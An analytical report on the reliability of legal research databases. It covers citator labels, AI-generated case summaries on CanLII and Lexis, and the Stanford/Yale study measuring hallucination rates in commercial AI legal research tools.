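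False alarms are a larger problem in practice than in tests. Gao's early test used about 1,000 records, of which 149 involved overruled Supreme Court opinions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90 per cent of the overrulings, and only Mistral Large's warnings were right more than 80 per cent of the time, so at least a fifth of Claude's warnings were wrong.

A good score on a test rich in overrulings does not carry over to a whole database. Suppose a model found 90 per cent of the overrulings in such a test and three quarters of its warnings were right. It would give about 135 correct warnings and 45 false ones. The false warnings would come from some 850 harmless records, a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. At the same rates, in 10,000 citations of which only 100 were overrulings, the model would find 90 of them and raise more than 500 false alarms, so only about one warning in seven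 would be right. The true figure may be better, because many ordinary citations are easy to dismiss.

vLex dealt with this by keeping its editors. LawSites reports that the company's AI could label about 60 per cent of relationships with enough confidence, and that a team in Virginia spent two years reviewing more than 700,000 references one by one. Paxton, a start-up that uses no human editors, reported 94 per cent accuracy on 2,400 examples from a dataset called CaseHOLD. According to Demir and Canbaz, the task in that dataset is only to determine from a single sentence whether a case was overruled.

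Free Law Project may provide a better test. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) reports that thirty librarians, lawyers and court clerks had worked through more than 7,600 citations in Supreme Court cases. At least two people read each case, a third breaks ties, and an "ambiguous" label covers citations on which the experts cannot agree. The organisation is building its own citator, so it has a stake in the results, but it plans to publish the data, and anyone will then be able to test a competing product on it.

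### When software reads the flags

A human researcher who sees no flag on *Arden* may still notice that the case is old, or remember hearing about *Birch*. An AI research tool answering from *Arden* may have only the text and whatever signal came with it. Walters gave this as a reason for connecting vLex's assistant to a citator, since without one "you could be creating research memos based on overturned law". *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) found that commercial tools gave answers based on overturned law.

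Citators now supply their labels directly to such software. Midpage, a legal research company, provides each treatment as a set of data fields, with a category of "Negative", "Caution" or "Neutral", an explanation and a supporting quotation. The quotation lets a program or a person check the label against the court's words. But Midpage does not analyse citations from lower courts or courts in other jurisdictions. This is reasonable because such courts usually cannot overrule the case, but a lower court's remark that *Birch* had ended *Arden*'s authority could help reveal an error in the label on *Birch*.

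A missing label can therefore mean that someone examined the later cases and found nothing, that an editor made a mistake, or that nobody looked. Paxton's *Citations and AI Citator* warns users that a missing badge does not mean the case is verified good law. A lawyer can read that warning on the help page, but a program that receives an empty field will not have it unless a developer has included it in the program's instructions.

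AI-written summaries of negative treatment also depend on the citator's labels. A Westlaw feature from Thomson Reuters summarises up to 20 documents from KeyCite's list of negative treatments for a case. If an editor has labelled the overruling decision as positive, it presumably will not be on that list, and the summary can omit the overruling even if it accurately describes every document it covers.

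Some systems have provided citations without editorial labels. Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announced in August that AI agents on Google's legal platform can search CourtListener's cases and citation networks. *Is CourtListener Reliable*, a post by the legal technology vendor Vaquill, points out that CourtListener showed which opinions cited *Chevron*, a famous precedent on the powers of federal agencies, but did not flag that the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. An agent would have to read the later decision to find that out. Free Law Project planned to launch its own citator in 2026, with an "unverifiable" category for treatments that its model cannot classify confidently. This would at least let software distinguish unresolved cases from cases with no negative treatment.

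## AI-written summaries in CanLII and Lexis

LexisNexis still relies on human editors for the treatment labels in Shepard's, but both LexisNexis and CanLII use AI much more for headnotes and summaries. AI-written text now describes hundreds of thousands of decisions that no editor had summarized. There is good evidence that people find this text useful, but very little evidence about how often it is wrong.

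### What CanLII has added

The Federation of Law Societies of Canada founded CanLII in 2001 as a non-profit. Its website had nearly 23 million visits in 2025, according to The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026), and its users include journalists, students and people representing themselves in court. Lexum, a software company that CanLII bought in 2018, builds and runs the site.

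Sobowale (2023), in *Lexum pilot project using AI to summarize cases expands*, reported that Lexum's program began summarising decisions from Saskatchewan in April 2023. In *AI-Powered Summaries for Saskatchewan Case Law Launched in Beta Mode on CanLII*, Lexum promised summaries of all the province's decisions, old and new, and disclosed at the foot of the post that AI had written much of it. Lexum then ran the program on the historical case law of four provinces. According to Lexum's *AI-Powered Case Analysis Added on CanLII for All Case Law*, the program processed 213,000 decisions, at least 97 per cent of each province's total. Most of the decisions it could not process were too long or too short.

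Lexum's *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections*, from spring 2026, lists a much larger set of projects, with more than 950,000 summaries of decisions and legislation. Federal case law makes up just over half. Lexum's completion percentages suggest that this total includes about 18,000 documents it had to exclude, so the number of summaries online may be closer to 930,000. The number of separate decisions could be lower still if Lexum counts a decision's English and French summaries separately.

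A full summary of a decision covers the facts, the procedural history, each side's arguments, the issues, the outcome and the reasons. Lexum's *From AI Summaries to AI Enrichments* describes several smaller additions, including a summary of two or three sentences that appears in search results. The program also writes a descriptive title as an alternative to the case name, picks out keywords, and assigns each document to one or more of about 40 areas of law. In the 2026 projects, Ontario decisions received more than 169,000 of these smaller additions.

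Courts and tribunals can buy the same technology for their own websites. New Mexico has used it to summarise all its case law back to the 1990s. Lexum's *The Copyright Board of Canada Provides Users With AI-Generated Summaries* describes a smaller project, covering 528 documents that the Board issued and published on its website, where staff can generate summaries from the administrative interface. The Board marks the summaries as automatic and non-official. This is a sensible precaution, because readers have more reason to mistake a summary for the tribunal's own words when it appears on the tribunal's site.

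### Headnotes for the other 80 per cent of Lexis

LexisNexis' *6 Enhancements to Lexis+ AI That Improve Legal Research and Drafting Workflow* (2024) announced AI headnotes in July 2024. The company said that human researchers had never analysed about 80 per cent of cases. It would now use AI to generate headnotes for every case, while its attorney-editors would continue to write them for key cases. Dewey B Strategic's *LexisNexis Enhances Lexis AI with New Features AI Models and Graphing* (2024) quotes the press release as promising coverage "across the entire collection".

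In June 2025, CRIV, the committee through which American law librarians deal with publishers, noted that Lexis had added AI summaries of headnotes, along with case briefs that set out the issue, rule, application and conclusion. If the headnote summaries draw on AI-written headnotes as well as human ones, a lawyer could be reading one program's summary of another program's summary.

*Faster Insight Across Your Legal Research with AI Summaries in Lexis+* (DiNatale, 2026) describes summaries that appear when a user opens a decision of more than 5,000 characters that lacks an editorial summary and headnotes. They also appear for long agency decisions and sections of administrative codes. CanLII's summaries, by contrast, are prepared in bulk by Lexum and stored. If Lexis generates a new summary each time, two lawyers may see slightly different accounts of the same case, and a lawyer may report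 an error that no one else will see.

Most of these cases would otherwise have no summary, because nobody was going to pay an editor to describe a routine decision on a late filing. An imperfect summary may well be more useful than none. But routine decisions have few readers, so an error in a summary can stay up for years before anyone notices.

### From the page to the search index

Lexum is gradually adding the AI-written summaries to CanLII's search index. This matters more than the number of summaries, because AI-written text now affects which cases people find. A summary that appears only in a tab beside the decision can mislead only someone who has already found the case.

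A search engine looks up each query in an index, a list of words with the documents that contain each one, rather than scanning all four million documents. Until recently, the words indexed for a decision came from the decision itself and a few details such as its name and date. Once the index includes the AI-written summary, a search can also return a decision because of words that appear only in the summary.

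The main reason for doing this is that searches in one language often miss rulings written in the other. Lexum's *A New Chapter Begins for Bilingual Legal Research on CanLII* gives the example of the Ontario Court of Appeal, which writes mostly in English but is cited by lawyers across Canada. Someone searching in French would not normally find its rulings unless the Supreme Court of Canada, which publishes in both languages, had reviewed them. Bilingual lawyers ran every search in both languages, but people who read only French could not.

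Suppose the invented *Arden v. Pell* is an English-only decision from Ontario. A tenant who searches for *locateur*, the French word for a landlord, now finds *Arden* because the word appears in its French summary, though not in the decision itself. This is a real gain, and human translators would have been prohibitively expensive.

The French search depends entirely on the summary, though. If *Arden* also decided something about a landlord's duty to make repairs and the program left that out, an English search for "repairs" would still find the case from the judge's own words, but a French search would not. The tenant is still better off than before, when no French search would have found *Arden*, but may wrongly assume that a French search now covers everything.

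Lexum also limits its AI additions to roughly 30 per cent of the case law in Quebec, Ontario and British Columbia, because processing those provinces' whole collections would cost too much. It gives priority to the documents most likely to set precedents. That is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but someone has to predict which decisions will matter, and the rest remain as hard to find in the other language as before.

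The short summaries affect the next stage, when a researcher decides which results to open. Search results traditionally show a snippet of the document around the search term. On CanLII, a two-sentence AI summary can now replace it. The summary probably gives a better idea of the case than the snippet would, but the snippet was in the judge's words.

CanLII's newer AI tool, Search+, adds another step to the selection of documents. *Canadian Legal Information Institute unveils AI-powered search assistant CanLII Search+* (So, 2026) reported its launch in February 2026. The tool turns a user's plain-language question into a formal query. It can then analyse up to 25 of the results, score them for relevance and link to the important paragraphs. It scores the documents themselves, which is a safeguard against bad summaries. But it can only score what the search has found, and the search presumably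 uses the index that contains the summaries.

In *Here's what shaped the development of CanLII Search+*, Lexum's head of technology, Morissette, explains why the company did not build a tool that researches a question and produces a finished report. He thinks such tools are not reliable enough yet, and that users cannot easily spot their shortcomings and recover. Search+ shows its query so that users can change it. A gap in the index is harder to guard against, because a user who never sees *Arden* has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

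LexisNexis also promotes its AI headnotes as a way to find similar decisions by their points of law, so a wrong headnote could do the same damage as a misfiled one in West's Key Number System.

### What a 90 per cent accuracy rate might mean

The only accuracy figure for CanLII's summaries is the 90 per cent that Sobowale reported in December 2023. Sobowale does not explain what was measured, and the figure could mean very different things.

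A lawyer might accept errors in 10 per cent of *summaries* but would surely be alarmed by errors in 10 per cent of *statements*. Suppose each summary makes ten statements. If 10 per cent of summaries contain an error, and nearly all of those contain just one, about 1 per cent of statements are wrong. If 10 per cent of statements are wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary has no errors is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so about 65 per cent of summaries would have at least one.

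Pierre-Paul Lemyre, then Lexum's vice-president of business development, acknowledged that the program handled cases with two or three issues fairly well but could mix up the issues or ignore some of them in more complicated cases. He was less worried about hallucinations, because the program could use only the contents of the case file. Francis Barragan, CanLII's chief executive, makes a similar argument about Search+ in the Law Society of BC's podcast *How AI is powering legal research at CanLII*, where he says the tool "cannot invent a decision".

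This argument is right that a program that starts from a real decision has no need to make up a citation, but the program can still misdescribe the decision. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three general AI tools on questions about a supplied set of documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 per cent for Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents. Forty answers is a small sample, and answering questions across many documents is probably harder than summarising one. Still, the result shows that restricting a model to the right documents does not eliminate false statements.

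The errors in that test also clustered, averaging four in each faulty Gemini answer. If errors cluster the same way in summaries, the 65 per cent calculated above is too high, because the same number of errors would fall in fewer summaries.

Lexum has since changed both its model and its prompts, the instructions that the model receives with each decision. It reports better handling of references, clearer structure, and more consistent names and legal terms across the two languages, but gives no error rates from before or after the changes. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the newest summaries are very likely better than the first ones. However, Lexum says it is still rolling out the improvements across CanLII, so the database presumably contains both older and newer summaries.

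### A survey of usefulness and trust

Lexum also cites a December 2025 study by the market research firm Lux Insights. Users mainly valued the summaries for deciding whether a document was worth reading. They had more confidence in CanLII's AI than in general chatbots because it links to the official text, avoids misquotes and seems more reliable.

These findings are users' opinions. Someone who reads a summary but not the decision can't tell whether the summary is accurate, however satisfied they are with it. An earlier Lux Insights survey had similar aims. The Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Evaluating AI-Generated Summaries on CanLII* (2024) describes a seven-minute questionnaire and 16 longer interviews to assess how useful the summaries are and how much support they have.

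When lawyers use summaries to screen decisions, the riskier error is one that makes a relevant decision look irrelevant. A lawyer misled this way about *Arden* moves on and never learns of the mistake. If the summary instead makes *Arden* look relevant when it isn't, the lawyer opens the decision, sees the mistake and loses five minutes. User complaints, which Lexum invites, will therefore tend to reveal the second kind of error and miss the first.

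### Measuring omissions and misstatements

Elaraby and Litman (2025) provide the closest independent measurement in *ARC*, which tested eight AI models on 1,049 CanLII decisions. These belong to a collection of about 28,000 decisions with summaries, according to *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026). Experts had marked each sentence in the 1,049 decisions that stated an issue, a reason or a conclusion. These sentences made up less than 8 per cent of the average decision but two thirds of the human-written summary, so a summariser has to find a few important sentences in a document of more than 4,000 words.

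Elaraby and Litman used GPT-4o to break the important arguments into single facts. Each of the eight models then summarised the decisions at about the same length as the human summaries. Another AI model checked whether each fact was in the summary, missing from it or misstated. Across the full set, the models misstated between 3.1 and 5.7 per cent of the facts and left out between 27.8 and 46.9 per cent. Omissions were roughly eight to eleven times as common as misstatements.

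Even at the low misstatement rate of 3 per cent, about 46 per cent of summaries that should convey 20 facts will contain at least one misstatement, if the errors are independent. That share would again be lower if errors clustered in particular summaries.

None of this gives an error rate for CanLII. All eight models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and Lexum almost certainly uses a stronger model. The larger models in the test generally left out less. The models also received only a generic instruction to summarise, whereas Lexum asks for specific headings such as issues and reasons. "Missing" is a harsh word for a fact that the human summariser included and the model did not, because any short summary leaves things out. When two legal experts rated how well 90 other summaries covered the important arguments, they agreed only moderately.

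The pattern of omissions is more likely than the exact rates to carry over to stronger models. The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, and tended to use material from the beginning and end of a decision. A summary of *Arden* with these faults would report that the appeal court affirmed the judgment but might omit a condition from the middle of the decision, such as a rule that a tenant must first ask for reasons in writing. This resembles the weakness Lemyre described in 2023. Readers are also least likely to spot this kind of error, because every sentence in the summary can be true.

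A publisher that uses a second AI model to check the first one's summaries may still miss mistakes. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests based on Korean court work, includes an example. South Korea's Supreme Court had rejected an appeal court's reasoning, held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, and sent the case back. One model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. Another accepted a summary that had the right outcome but omitted the Court's rebuttal of the lower court. Both models are fairly small, and two failures on one case are little evidence of how often checking fails. But the first failure is almost exactly the "reversed" for "affirmed" error in *Arden*, which ought to be among the easiest to catch.

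Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the summaries and headnotes that CanLII and Lexis users see. Leanna Simon, a law-firm research director who reported on CRIV's December 2025 call with LexisNexis, suggested that librarians ask the company about its testing methods and any quality metrics.

### 950,000 summaries at three error rates

Without a measured error rate, only hypothetical rates can illustrate the scale. If 1 per cent of 950,000 summaries contained a serious error, that would be 9,500 summaries. At 5 per cent the number would be 47,500, and at 10 per cent, 95,000.

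These totals overstate the harm in one way, because most decisions have few readers. An error in the summary of a leading case will mislead more people than a thousand errors in summaries of old tribunal rulings, though someone will probably report it sooner. A better measure would weight each error by how often people read the summary and how often a search depends on it.

Machine errors may also be less varied than human ones. Editors have different bad habits, while one model with one prompt can make the same mistake when summarizing every decision of a certain type. If it tends to omit the third issue in a case, it may do so thousands of times. But the publisher can then fix the prompt and summarize those decisions again, which is much easier than retraining a hundred editors.

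Estimating the real error rate would not be expensive. Lawyers could compare a random sample of 400 summaries with the decisions in 200 hours, at half an hour each. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of it, which is precise enough to distinguish 5 per cent from 1 or 10. Checking all 950,000 summaries at the same pace would take one person about 270 years of full-time work, so the services can't simply promise to review everything.

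### Labels, reviews and corrections

CanLII's labelling is fairly thorough. The Law Foundation of Ontario reports that every summary is clearly marked as AI-generated. The full summaries sit under a tab called "AI Analysis", and Lexum says each assertion links to the body of the decision. These links are probably the most useful safeguard against false statements, since a reader can check a statement in seconds. They help less with omissions, because there is no link to information the summary leaves out.

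CanLII relies largely on its users for corrections. *Overview of Artificial Intelligence in Common Legal Research Tools*, by the Action Committee, a body that supports Canada's courts, notes that users can give feedback on each AI analysis and advises them to compare the summaries with the full text. Lexum describes links, feedback and better prompts, but doesn't mention anyone reading each summary before publication. It has tested its subject tags against 500 decisions tagged by human editors, so it has experience checking output against human work.

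LexisNexis promises more human involvement, and said in 2024 that its attorney-editors would "personally oversee" the AI headnotes. That could mean anything from reading every headnote to checking a sample each month. The company's own figures make it unlikely that editors read every one. If they had never managed to analyse 80 per cent of the cases, they could hardly read all the new headnotes as carefully as they would their own.

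A label also has to be accurate about who wrote the text. In 2024 a Canadian law professor asked Lexis+ AI to summarise a Supreme Court of Canada decision on Senate reform. National Magazine's *Law professor gives Lexis AI a failing grade* reports that the tool returned existing headnotes word for word as "case summaries". Copied headnotes may well be more reliable than newly generated text, but a user who thinks AI wrote them will trust or distrust them for the wrong reasons.

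### No known filing based on a stored summary

As of early December 2026, no publicly known court filing or decision repeats an error from an AI summary or headnote stored on CanLII or Lexis. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions the nearest American example, a federal case from October 2026 in which a person admitted filing propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. That tool is a different kind of product, a question-answering system that writes a new answer for each user.

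In the Canadian case *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (Myers, 2026), a written argument cited real cases with correct CanLII references but attributed quotations to them that they do not contain. The judge wondered whether this was "the next generation of AI hallucinations". A working link to CanLII did not guarantee that the lawyer had described the case correctly. But nothing known about *Kapahi* connects the false quotations to CanLII's summaries, which paraphrase decisions and are not presented as the judge's words.

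The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because errors caused by bad summaries are hard to trace. If a lawyer misstates a real case after reading one, the mistake looks like an ordinary misreading, which is common. The judge may correct it or miss it, but has little reason to ask whether the lawyer relied on an AI summary. Invented cases are easier to catch because the other side looks for them, fails to find them and suspects AI.

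Researchers could look for such cases much as Bibas looked for copied headnotes, by searching court filings for wording that matches a CanLII summary but not the decision itself. This would be easier with CanLII than with Lexis because CanLII's summaries are free to read. If a filing repeated a mistake from a summary, that would be strong evidence that an AI error had passed from a reference database into a court filing.

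## The Stanford test of AI legal research tools

Nobody has published an error rate for the summaries stored on CanLII and Lexis, but researchers have measured one for a related product. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also sell tools that answer lawyers' questions using documents retrieved from the company's database. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions, even though their databases held real law.

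The article came out in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. Both companies have launched new products since the test, so the rates are out of date. The individual errors are still informative because they show how a tool can start from a sound database and still misstate the law.

### Four groups of questions

The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three drew on derivative text. Lexis+ AI had access to treatises and practical guides along with cases and statutes, and AI-Assisted Research retrieved West's headnotes, Key Numbers and KeyCite flags. Ask Practical Law AI used only guides and articles by the company's lawyer-editors. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, answer without any documents.

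Eighty of the questions were general legal research, including bar exam problems and questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. Seventy depended on place or time, such as a point on which federal appeals courts disagree. Another 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

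Magesh and colleagues registered the questions on 22 March 2024, before running them (except for one they had already tried), so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. They reworded some questions afterwards. Leaving those out lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points.

Three people scored the answers. A fourth, who had not seen their scores, then rescored a random sample of 48 using only the written instructions, and gave the same label to 41 of them, or 85.4 per cent. Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

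*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 0 if the scorers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which is good for a task that needs legal judgement, although two scorers still disagreed on about one answer in seven. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37 per cent of the answers.

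### Correct, grounded, or neither

The scorers gave each answer up to two labels. The first label, for correctness, was "correct" if the answer was true and relevant, "incorrect" if it contained anything false, and "refusal" if the tool declined to answer or wrote something irrelevant.

Magesh and colleagues also labeled correct answers by whether their citations supported them. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is "grounded". If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which has nothing to do with marriage, it is "misgrounded". If it has no citation, it is "ungrounded".

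The labels combine into three outcomes. An answer is accurate if it is both correct and grounded. It is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. An ungrounded answer is treated more leniently than a misgrounded one because it makes no false claim about a source.

This scheme marks a long answer incorrect if it contains a single false sentence, even an unimportant one, but marks an answer that covers only part of the question correct if everything in it is true. AI summaries of Canadian decisions omitted facts much more often than they misstated them, so the scheme may miss a common fault.

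The scorers used "grounded" in the lawyer's stricter sense, so an answer that faithfully reported a case from the wrong jurisdiction was misgrounded.

### What each tool got right

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

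With 202 questions, a rate of 17 per cent has a margin of error of about five points, so the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is too large to be due to chance.

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. With incomplete answers excluded, its rate was 46 per cent, close to those of GPT-4 (47 per cent) and Westlaw's tool (44 per cent), while the rate for Lexis+ AI was 21 per cent.

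Retrieval helped most with obscure facts. GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of the ten questions about who wrote an opinion. The Lexis and Westlaw tools hallucinated on none of them, though most of their answers were incomplete. On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, however, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Westlaw's tool nine times. A general model has probably seen such rules many times in training, and retrieving loosely relevant documents can distract a model.

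The test included 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another. These companies' tools should have done well on them, since each company owns a citator. Lexis+ AI answered eight accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered two. The questions came from a dataset of Shepard's labels, some of which are wrong, but those errors can hardly explain scores this low.

### Real cases, false answers

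*Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned people who obtain a loan by fraud and must compensate the lender. The law gives them credit for any part of the property they have returned. The Supreme Court held that "property" means the money the bank lent, not the collateral it took over. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers*, a real case on the right subject, for the opposite of its holding, stating that receiving the collateral does count as a return of part of the loan.

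Judicial opinions make this mistake easy, because a judge often sets out an argument at length before rejecting it. A model that attributes the argument to the judge can report it as the law. In another answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

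Lexis+ AI made a different kind of mistake with *Byrd v. State* (2023). It described a Missouri law that made it a crime to sleep or camp on state-owned land without permission, and cited *Byrd*. The description came from the opinion, but the answer left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case.

Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers to identify the likely causes of each hallucination, which could have more than one. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool and 28 per cent of those from Lexis+ AI. Retrieval of the wrong material contributed to 20 per cent of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool and 47 per cent of those from Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong" doctrine in criminal law, for example, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept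 with a similar name.

The researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received, so nobody outside Thomson Reuters can rule out that a bad headnote contributed to the *Robers* answer. It seems more likely that the model misread accurate text, as Ask Practical Law AI clearly did in one case. That tool described an overruled test for abortion laws as current and cited three of the company's own articles, all of which discussed the overruling and one of which mentioned it in the title. The study is good evidence that errors can arise when a model answers from a database, but it did not measure how many errors were already in the database.

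### An old rule inside a newer case

Some answers relied on a later case's account of an earlier one. When asked about the standard of review for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive Shepard's symbol. *Reynolds* described the *Casey* standard, and the tool presented that description as current law. The researchers ran this question as a trial before the main test, so it does not count towards the rates.

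In *Arturo D.*, the California Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant when the driver failed to produce identity documents. The court later overturned that decision in *People v. Lopez*. In the main test, Lexis+ AI described the *Arturo D.* rule as good law and cited *Lopez* as support.

These are errors in derivative descriptions of cases. An opinion is a primary text for what its own court decides, but its description of an earlier case is derivative, much like a headnote. That description may be accurate when the judge writes it and become misleading years later, and nobody revises the opinion.

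The same thing could happen with *Birch v. Cole*, the invented decision that overrules *Arden*. Suppose the judge in *Birch* begins by explaining *Arden*'s rule that tenants can recover double their deposit. A search for "double recovery" may well return that paragraph, because it matches the question more closely than the later paragraph rejecting the rule. The model then receives a clear statement of the rule from the state's highest court, in a case that is still good law. The red flag on *Arden* makes no difference, because the tool has not retrieved that case.

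Checking the cited case may not reveal this kind of error either. A lawyer who opens *Robers* will soon find that the answer is wrong, but one who opens *Reynolds* will find a court describing the undue burden standard, which seems to confirm the answer. To discover the problem, the lawyer has to look up *Casey* as well. A developer could reduce the risk by having the software check the citator status of both the case that contains a retrieved passage and every case named in it.

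Citator flags may have made some errors harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. For example, its answer about when a court can decide related claims together included an exception found in a 2003 Missouri decision, which the state's supreme court had since overruled on that issue. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case with a red flag. If so, readers saw the false statement without the flagged citation, which would have been their best clue to the error.

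### The dispute over access

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the company's objection that this tool was never meant for general research into cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, but when Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, it corrected the mistake.

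Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that the refusals illustrated its main point, the lack of transparency about these products. Geek Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024) objected that the authors made the refusals look sinister, when Thomson Reuters had not yet released the tool to any academic institution.

The complaint about the comparison was fair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, and when they ran the questions on it in late May, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

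LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* uses the first version of the study to advertise that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's. This is true of the comparison with Ask Practical Law AI, but the ratio was about one and a half against Westlaw's research tool.

### What counts as a hallucination

LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext that the company's analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what counts as a hallucination. By the company's narrower definition, a linked citation is hallucination-free if the link leads to a real document.

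The researchers replied that, by that standard, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in response to every question and still be "hallucination-free". They are surely right that lawyers care about more than whether a case exists. The narrow promise still has some value, because it rules out invented cases, but customers could easily take it to mean much more.

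Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. One executive seemed to use it only for invented cases and statutes, and another for any answer that is plausible but completely false. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn, who ran product management at Westlaw, proposed saying "errors" instead. Dahn agreed with the researchers that a real case cited for the wrong point can worry customers as much as an invented one.

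Dahn thought that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer carries little risk, because a researcher who reads the case will notice. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers, argues that such an answer may be worse than an invented case, because the source looks authoritative and the user may trust it. The disagreement is mostly about whether lawyers read the cases. If they do, Dahn is right about most of these errors, though he concedes that checking the cited sources can fail to expose an entirely wrong answer, as it might with the *Casey* answer.

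He also wrote that even at an error rate of 1 per cent, "100% of answers need to be checked". The researchers had raised this as a problem for the vendors, because checking every statement uses up some of the time the tool is supposed to save. Dahn replied that a tool can be worth using if it leads lawyers to the right cases faster, and said customers had told him it saved them hours.

### Could Westlaw's tool have been 90 per cent accurate?

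Thomson Reuters said its own tests found AI-Assisted Research to be about 90 per cent accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford figure was much worse partly because the study used types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

The less realistic questions lowered the overall hallucination rate of Westlaw's tool. It hallucinated on 23 per cent of the false-premise questions and 17 per cent of the factual ones, compared with 34 per cent of the general research questions and 41 per cent of those that depended on place or time. Without the first two groups, its overall rate rises from 33 to 37 per cent. No mixture of the four groups would bring that rate below 17 per cent.

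Customers' questions may still have been easier than the study's questions within each group. The researchers deliberately chose hard ones because, they said, they were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating how often an average user gets a false answer. The company's graders may also have forgiven minor errors that the Stanford scorers counted. It is hard to say more because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grades.

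Answer length explains part of the difference in error rates between the two companies' tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more room for a false statement. If errors were independent and equally likely in every word, an error rate of 17 per cent at 219 words would rise to about 25 per cent at 350. That increase is roughly half the gap between the two tools.

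### Newer tests, mostly without the market leaders

LexisNexis released a second-generation version of Lexis+ AI in April 2024, as the first round of testing ended. Its current product is Lexis+ with Protégé, which it expanded in October 2026, according to The Legal Wire's *What’s behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). Westlaw now offers CoCounsel. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the rates from the Stanford test to these products, but also notes that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

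The largest independent test of legal research tools since then is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems. It compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI on 200 questions from law firms. The AI products scored between 78 and 81 per cent for accuracy, with ChatGPT at 80. The lawyers scored 71 per cent, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025).

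The specialist products outscored ChatGPT mainly on their sources, by an average of six points. This suggests that a legal database still helps a tool find proper authority, even when a general model with web search gets the law right about as often.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are missing from the results. Lexis+ AI had withdrawn from every task except legal research in an earlier Vals report, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, but did not appear in the research report either. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says at least one major vendor took the test but did not want its results made public. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, which probably makes them more willing to take part, but the published scores may therefore be better than those of the whole market.

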